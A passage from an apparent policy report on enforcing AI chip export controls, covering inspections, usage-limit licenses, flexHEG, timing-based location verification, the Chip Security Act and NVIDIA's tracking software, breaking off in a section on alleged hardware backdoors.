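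Surprise is just as important. A later surprise visit would probably have exposed the Malaysian smuggler who kept 2,400 chips in a data center only until inspectors had seen them. Rehman rightly objects that the periodic audits in the Chip Security Act would not have to be random, though the acceptable amount of notice depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Two days' notice would be tolerable for a count at a very large site, since nobody can bring 12,500 working servers back from China in that time, but it would be long enough for someone to fill a small room with borrowed servers.

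Refusing an inspection also has to be worse for the owner than failing one. In Ukraine, the American office did not enforce its deadlines for reporting lost weapons, and the United States would have struggled to punish Ukraine without helping Russia. Commerce has a more credible threat. Under a policy it announced in 2022, if a foreign government blocks a check on a company for 60 days, the company goes on a public list of buyers that BIS could not verify. After another 60 days without a check, the company can go on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology.

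Those 120 days are too long for AI chips, because a company could finish a training run or empty the building in that time. A better rule would stop new deliveries, repairs and software updates within a week of a refusal. That would deter large cloud companies, but not shell companies.

States can also refuse inspections they have agreed to. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 short-notice inspections of each other's nuclear forces a year. Both sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The United States declared Russia in violation and withheld some of its own data, but its inspectors had still not returned when the treaty expired in February 2026. If China refused inspections under an AI treaty, the seals on its chips would be useless to other countries because their inspectors could not check them,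 but a usage limit protected by tamper resistance might keep working for a while.

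## Equipment that needs a current key to work, and usage limits on AI chips

A usage limit could keep restricting AI chips after a state had turned inspectors away, because each chip would stop working when its license expired. American nuclear weapons and military GPS receivers already depend on codes or keys controlled by someone other than the user. These controls have a good record, but mostly with users who wanted them to work. Usage limits for AI chips are still only designs, and all of them rely on a signing key that would be extremely valuable to a thief.

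### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists terrorists and rogue American troops among the people a PAL should stop, but identifies America's allies as the original concern. In 1960, congressional inspectors visiting Europe found aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear weapons and foreign pilots. At one airfield the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons assigned to NATO in 1962.

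Higher command keeps a weapon's code and sends it with an authorized order, so the people guarding the weapon don't hold it. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, arming a weapon takes two different codes, entered at about the same time, so that no individual can do it alone. The military usually changes the codes on a regular schedule. If a change is late, the weapon still works with the old code.

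The armed services resisted permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because they feared a lock might keep a weapon from working in a war. They later accepted PALs partly because locked weapons were safer to disperse in a crisis. Installation was slow, and when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL.

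There is no public record of anyone arming a nuclear weapon by defeating its permissive action link (PAL), but Strategic Air Command may have defeated a similar lock by setting its code to eight zeros. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in a 2004 memo cited by AMU Edge, a university website, that the command had used this code at all Minuteman silos so that crews could launch faster. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code.

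The Navy left PALs off the weapons on its submarines, which can be hard to reach by radio. It relied on launch procedures that required most of the crew to take part, and added a coded control only much later.

### Military GPS receivers

GPS satellites broadcast an open signal for everyone and encrypted signals for the military. A receiver works out its position by generating the same code as the satellite and measuring the delay between the two. It can't generate the military code without the current key. This keeps enemies from using the encrypted signals and makes it very hard for them to fool a military receiver with a fake signal.

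NSA produces the keys for military GPS receivers. A soldier loads them from a handheld device and must replace them before they expire. Newer receivers accept keys in encrypted form, so someone who steals a loading device learns little. Dozens of allied governments also get receivers and keys under agreements with the Pentagon. If the keys expire, the receiver can normally still use the civilian signal, which is easier to jam or fake.

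The operator, the Air Force, caused the worst known failure. In January 2010 it installed new software in the ground system that controls the GPS satellites, and as many as 10,000 military receivers were useless for days, while civilian receivers kept working. The software was incompatible with one manufacturer's receivers, and the Air Force had not tested them together.

Users have also avoided the keyed equipment. Many American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan carried commercial Garmin receivers, which were lighter and easier to use and needed no keys, but lacked the military receivers' protection against fake signals.

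### Why these locks hold

The United States never had many more than 31,000 nuclear weapons, while NVIDIA probably sells millions of data-center chips a year. Guards protect the weapons day and night, so a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a weapon, only has to resist tampering until the guards recover a stolen weapon. Nearly all the custodians are loyal and would report a broken lock.

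Weapon designers also learned to make the lock part of the weapon's design. They attached the first PALs to existing circuits, then realized that someone could wire around them, so they put later ones deep inside the weapon. With the most advanced types, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass disables the weapon until a factory rebuilds it.

GPS receivers have fewer of these advantages. The military has bought hundreds of thousands of them, and soldiers carry them into battle, where an enemy can capture them. They are still secure because a receiver with expired keys doesn't contain what it needs to use the encrypted signal. An AI chip, however, already contains everything it needs to multiply numbers. A license check only blocks the chip from doing so, and an attacker only has to disable the check.

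The main proposals for AI chips differ mostly in how hard this would be.

### Offline licenses

The simplest proposal needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware update that would stop a chip from computing without a license from a regulator. The license is a small file containing the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its secret key.

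When the chip starts up, it looks for a license in its memory. It checks that the license is for this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has already used, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The chip then records the license as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

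The license can arrive by email or on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection. That is why the method is called offline licensing.

The chip must permanently record which licenses it has used, or the owner could reuse the same one forever. Petrie suggests recording them in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore. An existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each license used one fuse and the regulator issued licenses weekly, 100 fuses would last less than two years, so the regulator might have to issue licenses that each allow more use.

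Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 has the security features this design needs. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. A physical attack could still defeat the design, though it might be hard to do this reliably to thousands of chips.

A single flawed firmware release could also defeat a license check, because chips that had not installed a later version could keep running the flawed one. NVIDIA made a similar mistake with a gaming card it launched in February 2021, which ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A few weeks later, the company accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. It put similar limits on other cards, and by May 2022 miners had software that fully unlocked them. Petrie expects a license check to be simpler than the mining limit because the chip doesn't have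 to recognize what kind of work it is doing. But an AI chip is worth far more than a gaming card, so attackers would try harder.

### A license for 10²¹ operations

A license could count operations instead of clock cycles. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the H100's top speed at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second. Suppose each license allows 10²¹ of these operations. At full load it would last

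10²¹ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 505,000 seconds,

or about 5.8 days. Real workloads rarely keep a chip fully busy. At 40% of top speed, the same license would last about 15 days.

A thief who stole 10,000 of these chips just after renewal could still perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties, before the chips stopped. If the owner had saved up ten licenses for each chip, the total would be 10²⁶. Petrie therefore suggests that, before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old ones.

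When the allowance runs out, Petrie's design stops the chip completely. The RAND version cuts the chip to 1% of its performance, so the 10,000 stolen chips would together compute about as fast as 100 normal ones. They would need more than a year and a half to perform another 10²⁵ operations.

An honest customer whose renewal was late would have the same problem. One stopped chip can hold up a training run on thousands of others, so a sensible customer would keep a spare license on every chip, and a thief who stole a chip would then get its spare license too.

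### Thousands of small locks

A firmware check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's embedded off-switches would replace it with thousands of small circuits called security blocks, scattered across the chip. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as a switch that routes data left or right. If enough blocks shut off, the chip's results are useless.

Every block has an allowance of zero when it powers on. It generates a random number and sends it through the owner to the authorizer, who signs it. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation. As in remote attestation, using a new random number each time makes old replies useless. The block stores only a public key, so an attacker who reads its circuits finds no secret.

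A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. An attacker with an ion beam would have to make thousands of precise edits on every chip without damaging nearby essential circuits. This raises the cost of unlocking each additional chip, which is *c* in the earlier calculation of attack costs.

Thousands of identical blocks would also share the same flaws, so Petrie would mix several designs, including some that use no cryptography and instead check parts of a long secret list that the authorizer also has. Someone would also have to audit the chip's layout for routes that bypass the blocks.

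Restarting a large site would be slow. If a data center with 100,000 chips lost power, and each chip had 1,000 blocks, the authorizer would need to sign 100 million random numbers, which would take almost three hours at 10,000 signatures a second. Some data centers also stay disconnected from outside networks to protect secrets, and their owners may not want to send out the roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers that Petrie expects from each chip.

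### A processor that enforces rules

A license limits how much a chip may compute, but not what it computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, could enforce more specific rules. Petrie and colleagues use this name for their sealed enclosure and separate processor, which they call the guarantee processor. The processor can both check and block data and instructions.

A rule might forbid any training run above 10²⁶ operations. To enforce it, the guarantee processors have to count operations across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000 operations between them. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by attaching a list of each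 chip's own count to the data. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

A developer could try to cheat by stopping just below the limit, saving the model, and loading it again as if it were new training data. The guarantee processor could block large amounts of unaudited data until it was at least three months old. Reaching 10²⁷ operations in steps of 10²⁶ would then take about 30 months.

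Other loopholes are harder to close. A developer could train several smaller models separately and combine them into one system elsewhere. A guarantee processor also can't detect whether someone searching for software flaws wants to fix or exploit them.

The rules would need updating, so each version of the firmware might expire after three months. A chip without the next version would stop working or fall back to a permanent set of basic rights, such as permission to run any program on a small cluster. These rights would limit a government's power over users, but nobody could fix a mistake in them without the users' cooperation.

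### How mature each one is

| Mechanism | What happens without a current key or license | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Nobody can arm the weapon | In service since the 1960s |
| Keyed GPS receiver | It loses the encrypted signals | In service worldwide |
| Offline license in firmware | The chip stops or slows down | Published design; the nearest products unlock paid features on ordinary processors |
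| Embedded off-switches | Essential circuits stop | Published design |
| flexHEG rule enforcement | The chip stops or keeps only basic functions | Design, with a prototype that only measures power use |
| Control shared by several states | Depends on how many must sign | Proposal; Ansari found no prototype |

Licensing could start in firmware, and the same licenses could later work on more secure hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer starts work, chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development.

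### Outages

Suppose a hospital uses AI chips to read scans, and a cyberattack takes the licensing office offline. If the chips' licenses must be renewed daily, the hospital loses its system the next day. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that the chip enforce its license locally, so that it can run each computation without contacting the office. Petrie would make licenses last for days and use satellite links or couriers as a backup.

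This helps with short outages, but every extra day gives a smuggler another day of computing. The regulator could set different rules for different chips, though. A hospital's 50 chips could have year-long licenses, because they are too few to train a leading model, while a cluster of 50,000 could renew theirs weekly. Chips that only run finished models could fall back to running models the regulator had already approved.

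The 2010 GPS failure suggests that mistakes by the authority are at least as likely as attacks on it. A regulator should try each change on a few hundred chips before sending it to the rest. If the regulator permanently lost its signing key, no chip could get another license, so it would need backup copies in several places, and a thief could target any of them.

### A stolen signing key

An attacker who stole the regulator's key could write unlimited licenses for every chip that accepts it. This is the most serious objection, because the theft would be very hard to undo. A stolen GPS key works only until the next key comes into use, but a license signing key has to work for years. In the embedded design, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it on existing chips. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could issue an update with a new public key, but a smuggler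 would not install it.

The key that signs the firmware is just as dangerous, since an attacker could use it to approve a version with no license check. In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and demanded that it remove its mining limit. The group leaked two NVIDIA certificates for signing Windows drivers, and criminals used them to disguise malware. Those certificates could not sign GPU firmware, but the attack shows that people will attack a chip company to get a usage limit removed.

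The best defenses limit in advance how much damage a stolen key can do. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips, so one theft would free perhaps 50,000 chips instead of millions. The keys should also stay inside sealed signing devices. The authority could require signatures from several organizations, which would also make the system harder to abuse.

### Sharing the key among states

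A government with sole power to issue licenses could withhold them to punish a company or pressure another country. Ansari considers this risk, rather than any technical problem, the main objection to remote disablement.

Shared control has a nuclear precedent. Britain hosted American Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963. Launching one required a British officer and an American officer, each with a key, so either country could prevent a launch.

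With more countries, a chip could require signatures from any *k* of *n* states. A thief would then need *k* keys to forge a license, and blocking one would take refusals from *n* − *k* + 1 states. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so requiring more signatures makes theft harder but obstruction easier. With five states and three signatures required, both numbers are three. If all five had to sign, theft would be very hard, but any one state could shut down the chips. If one signature were enough, disabling a chip would take all five states, but stealing any one key would unlock it.

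The cryptography for requiring several signers is well established. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, already requires at least three of seven trusted volunteers to take part when it uses its most important signing key. Getting states to agree on who signs would be much harder. Those states would also have to approve firmware updates, because otherwise NVIDIA could use an update to replace the list of signers on its own.

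Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring a few major states or blocs to agree unanimously to change the rules, but letting a majority extend the existing rules if talks break down. This would stop one state from letting every chip expire to win concessions.

A majority of states could still abuse the arrangement by secretly extending the old rules for their own data centers after everyone had agreed to stricter ones. Signed reports would show which rules each chip was using, but a state could claim that some of its chips were lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest sealed signing devices that number every approval and do not issue two that conflict.

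They are more worried that a state might secretly learn to unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign anything that would free its rivals'. In a simple model, they assume that winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much to a state as keeping the agreement, and that an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing to anyone. Cheating first then pays only if the cheater's chance *p* of winning the race satisfies

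1.5 × 0.9 × *p* > 1,

which means a chance of more than about 74%. Enforced rules could raise *p*, because the victims would need time to unlock their own chips after they discovered the cheating. If the agreement relied only on verification, they could respond at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases.

Licenses would still be useful for chips that nobody can inspect. If a government said that 5,000 of its chips had disappeared, the other states could refuse to license those chips, and an honest government would have no reason to object.

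## Location verification for AI chips

Location verification is the governance feature closest to general use. It only requires a chip to sign a message and reply quickly, while usage limits would need new firmware or new chips, and someone to issue the licenses. NVIDIA already runs a version of location verification, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring location checks, or something similar, for exported chips.

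A fast signed reply is good evidence that a chip is near its approved address. A slow or missing reply gives investigators a reason to look, but it doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. The method also can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, because those chips are still at their approved address.

### How the timing works

Suppose a data center in Singapore buys an AI chip. A verifier's server at a known address in Singapore sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and times the reply.

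Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km:

greatest distance in km = 100 × round trip in milliseconds.

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of the server. A reply sent through fiber from Shenzhen to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because cables don't run in straight lines and routers add delays.

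| Round trip to a server in Singapore | Greatest distance by fiber | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore, or nearby in Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | Parts of Southeast Asia, but not China |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Singapore or Shenzhen |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | Almost anywhere in East or South Asia |

A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A reply from Shenzhen could then arrive in about 17 milliseconds. The verifier in Singapore can still set a generous limit, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take about 13 milliseconds by radio.

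A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is, because a chip in Singapore on a congested network can reply as slowly as one in Shenzhen. A dishonest owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the method suits export controls, where the owner has to show that the chip is close to an approved place. IAPS calls this the anti-smuggling problem and considers it much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. In a worldwide search, an owner could delay the replies to some servers more than others and make the chip seem to be in the wrong country.

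Even the easier problem requires servers in the right places. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. To confirm that a chip in Hanoi is not in China, the verifier would need a server in the city and a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, or less if the signal might travel by radio.

Signing also takes time. If a chip needed 10 milliseconds to compute a signature, it could be beside the server and still appear to be as far as 1,000 km away. An error that large would be tolerable for a chip in Singapore but would make the check useless for one in Hanoi. Cryptographers solved this problem in the 1990s. The chip prepares a secret random number beforehand, combines it with the challenge in one very fast step, and replies at once. It signs a record of the exchange only after the timed part is over.

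### Why not use GPS?

GPS can locate a device to within a few meters, while the timing method is accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust that report. According to IAPS, equipment that costs about $200 can feed a receiver false signals. GPS signals also may not reach the inside of a data center.

A chip could instead report which cell towers or Wi-Fi routers it detects, as phones do. This is typically accurate to within 50 to 500 meters in cities, but an owner can fake those signals too, and the chip would need an antenna. The timing method probably needs no new hardware, and it is accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen.

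### Ways to cheat

The method depends on the secret key staying inside its chip. A smuggler with a copy of the key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to the chip, so the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds and the check would fail.

The key also has to be in the AI chip itself. If it were in a separate security chip on the server's circuit board, a smuggler could remove that chip, keep it running in Singapore and ship everything else to China.

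A verifier also needs to protect its own servers. A smuggler who controlled one could move it to Shenzhen, next to the stolen chips, where it would record fast replies from them. The verifier could detect the move by having its servers regularly time each other.

IAPS also warns about dark fiber, private lines with no other traffic to slow the signal. These lines could make a distant chip seem closer than it is to a verifier that estimates distance from typical internet speeds. Their signals still can't travel faster than light, so the verifier should use a limit based on the speed of light, even though it gives a less precise answer.

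All of these attacks take some effort, but a smuggler could instead unplug the network cable, and the chip would work as well as before. IAPS compares location verification to the registers that let phone networks refuse stolen handsets, but a phone is not much use without a network, while a cluster of AI chips can train a model with no outside connection. So, as with attestation, the verifier has to know which chips should be replying.

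### CSET's recommendations

CSET's September 2026 comparison is the most thorough public assessment of ways to locate a chip. CSET judged each method on its accuracy, security and repeatability, and on whether a verifier could confirm the result. It found GPS-like methods, inventory software and inspections by mail less robust than timing-based methods.

CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, so that they can test them. After this trial period, BIS could require the best methods or leave the choice open.

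It also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise each buyer could say it had resold the chip, and nobody would be responsible if the chip went missing. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

CSET prefers to have a BIS-certified third party run the timing servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The operator would still rely on NVIDIA for the firmware and the list of genuine keys.

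CSET offers qualified support. It expects the system to make smuggling more expensive, but warns that "significant shortcomings" limit the system's net value and have received too little attention.

### What it would cost

Some years earlier, IAPS estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is plausible for the timing checks alone, because checking five million chips once an hour would mean about 1,400 checks a second. A few ordinary servers could handle that, although the verifier would want more of them in different cities.

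CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems closer to what a working program would cost. Staff would have to write and maintain the firmware, help customers whose networks block the messages, and investigate failures. Twenty investigators at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, far more than the IAPS estimate for the whole system, but if they covered two million chips, that would be $2 per chip a year.

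### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Senate version of the bill, which covered high-performance AI chips in two export control categories. Each chip needed a "chip security mechanism" before export, which could mean periodic check-ins with a server or software that authenticates the chip. The bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. It did not require a kill switch.

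In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version. The text Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. It does not have to disable the chip or stop it from working outside an approved area (geofencing).

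Chips already abroad would come under the rule only when someone moved or resold them. If the bill became law in December 2026 and Commerce used the full year, NVIDIA might export another two million chips before the requirement applied. Rehman notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines and urges Commerce to move faster than the bill requires. This looks achievable because the methods Avellar recommends for chip exports should take about a year to put in place.

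The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted companies to validate the technology at global scale first. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports the bill and calls this demand a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. It adds that prototypes already work on NVIDIA's H100 and that NVIDIA has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

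The supporters have the stronger argument. The physics is simple, and CSET, which has some criticisms of location verification, thinks it could work at an acceptable cost. The bill also requires only feasible techniques and lets Commerce accept on-site audits instead. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the audit option protects customers who keep their chips offline.

The same flexibility is a weakness. Commerce could comply with the law by requiring announced audits, which smugglers have already defeated, and NVIDIA would not have to change its chips.

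Other critics doubt that location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. CSIS asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions, and whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology. The first objection is correct about rented chips but weaker against smuggling, because a chip that should be in Singapore and never replies from there is suspicious however other chips there are used.

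### The defense bill

By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so any measure in the final text is very likely to become law.

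Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval was needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that he backed the measures for the first time on December 3. The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, and that the bill's text might be out within days. According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

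One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A stricter ban could make smuggled Blackwells more valuable and so increase the need for location checks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The bill would not quite achieve that, because an inventory check shows only where a chip was on the day of the check.

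Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he said much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed. His original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licenses for operating advanced GPUs. This requirement would be a usage limit, with all the problems of protecting and sharing a signing key.

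### What NVIDIA has done

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of his company's AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. That December NVIDIA announced its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

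In private, NVIDIA seems to have been more confident. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had responded to the bill's requirements by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions. The claim rests on one lawmaker's recollection, but it fits what the company has since done.

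NVIDIA reportedly began by requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, it extended the requirement to use its Fleet Intelligence software to all neoclouds outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized locations.

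This goes further than a voluntary tool, but it has large gaps. In November the service covered about 100,000 GPUs, which is about 2% of the data-center chips NVIDIA may sell in a year. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a smuggler could avoid it by posing as a manufacturer, a university or a reseller. It also depends on customers installing the software. NVIDIA can refuse to sell more chips to a customer who doesn't, but the chips that customer already has will keep working.

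NVIDIA does not seem to have said whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. If only the host computer replies, the delay shows where the host computer is, and a smuggler could leave it in place and take the GPUs. Commerce would want to see the protocol and have an outside laboratory attack it before relying on the results.

### The Senate hearing

Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the main subjects as smuggling, NVIDIA's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Huang said he had never given her confidential information.

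Jensen Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, which he had not accepted in May 2025. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that NVIDIA had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He promised to share information with the government.

NVIDIA has also created the jobs of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the compliance chief will report to the board as well as to Huang. That should make it easier to report bad news about a large customer, but this arrangement does not provide the independent operator that CSET recommends.

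Huang wrote in the statement that he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Location checks would have made NVIDIA less reliant on its beliefs about customers. If thousands of chips that Megaspeed bought for Singapore had never sent a fast reply from there, NVIDIA could have asked why before the next shipment.

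### From a missed reply to an investigation

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. A drug company might have a use for that many chips, so the paperwork alone might not have raised suspicion. With location checks, a server in Mumbai would have timed a reply from the chips in the first shipment. A reply from Moscow, about 5,000 km away, would take at least 50 milliseconds. The exporter could have held back the remaining shipments within weeks.

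In other cases, a change in a chip's behavior would be the warning. The Malaysian smuggler who kept 2,400 chips in a data center until inspectors had seen them would also have passed a timing check, but only until the chips left. If all 2,400 had stopped responding in the same week, inspectors would have had good reason to return.

Chips that haven't been diverted also miss checks, because their owners move them, store them or lose their network connections. If two million chips are abroad, smugglers have diverted 1% of them, and 2% of the rest fail to reply quickly in a given month, then 39,600 legitimately held chips would miss checks that month, about twice the 20,000 that were diverted.

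| | Chips | Fail the check |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest | 1,980,000 | 39,600 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 59,600 |

Only about a third of the failures would involve a diverted chip, so penalizing every failure would mostly punish honest owners. Investigators could distinguish diversion from faults more reliably by looking at whole shipments. Faults tend to affect a few chips at a time or clear up in a day or two, while smugglers usually take the whole shipment permanently.

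Finding out why a chip missed a reply takes an inspection or a reliable report, as it did with the overdue weapons checks in Ukraine. Location verification is faster, since a server can check a chip every hour instead of once a year. But an early warning doesn't let the verifier cut off a missing chip, whereas the Navy can cut off a lost encryption device.

Location checks may need less protection than usage limits, because breaking a usage limit gives an attacker the whole value of the chip, while breaking a location check gives them only the chance to divert it unnoticed. If a chip sold in China for $10,000 more than it cost, an attack that cost more than $10,000 per chip would lose money, and many smugglers would find it cheaper to let the chips stop reporting their location and disappear. IAPS expects that timing checks combined with a registry would make faking locations at scale impractical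 for most non-state attackers.

A state-backed buyer may not care about losing money, so it could pay a laboratory to extract keys from chips and leave small computers in Singapore to answer the location checks in the chips' place. The checks would then be worse than useless, because passing them would make an inspection less likely. A verifier should therefore also inspect a random sample of the sites where every chip replies on time.

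### Rented chips

Location checks don't help with chips that a Chinese company rents abroad. The distance hardly affects the customer, because the fast communication during training happens between chips in the same building.

At the December hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Commerce had issued an interim final rule on remote access the month before, on November 16. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Huang scandal.

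An overseas data center needs an American license if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027.

American export rules score a chip by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800, so 12 million points is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, those chips would take just over six months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold. The limit would prevent a Chinese company from renting a frontier-sized cluster without a license, but the company could still do serious work on a smaller one.

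Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who the customers are. A data center could split one Chinese company's work among several customers registered in Singapore, and the chips' replies would not reveal it. Signed usage reports could show that hundreds of chips were working on one job, which would at least make separate small accounts look odd.

NVIDIA now reportedly requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. If a listed customer is a two-month-old company that wants 700 GPUs, someone still has to find out who owns it.

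## Alleged kill switches and backdoors in military and commercial chips

A location check lets an outsider learn something about where a chip is, so a buyer may wonder what else outsiders can do with the chip. For decades, people have alleged that military and commercial hardware contains hidden kill switches and backdoors. In the two best-known confirmed cases, the Crypto AG cipher machines and the pagers that exploded in Lebanon, intelligence agencies secretly controlled the company that supplied the equipment. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a foundry secretly adding a kill switch or backdoor to another company's chip.

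A search that finds no kill switch can't rule out a well-hidden one. But inspection can make a hidden switch less likely, and it makes cheating riskier for a company with a reputation to lose. A governance feature that the designer declares is also much easier to check than a hidden one.

### Two confirmed cases

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at about the same time. The explosions killed at least a dozen people, including two children, and wounded thousands.

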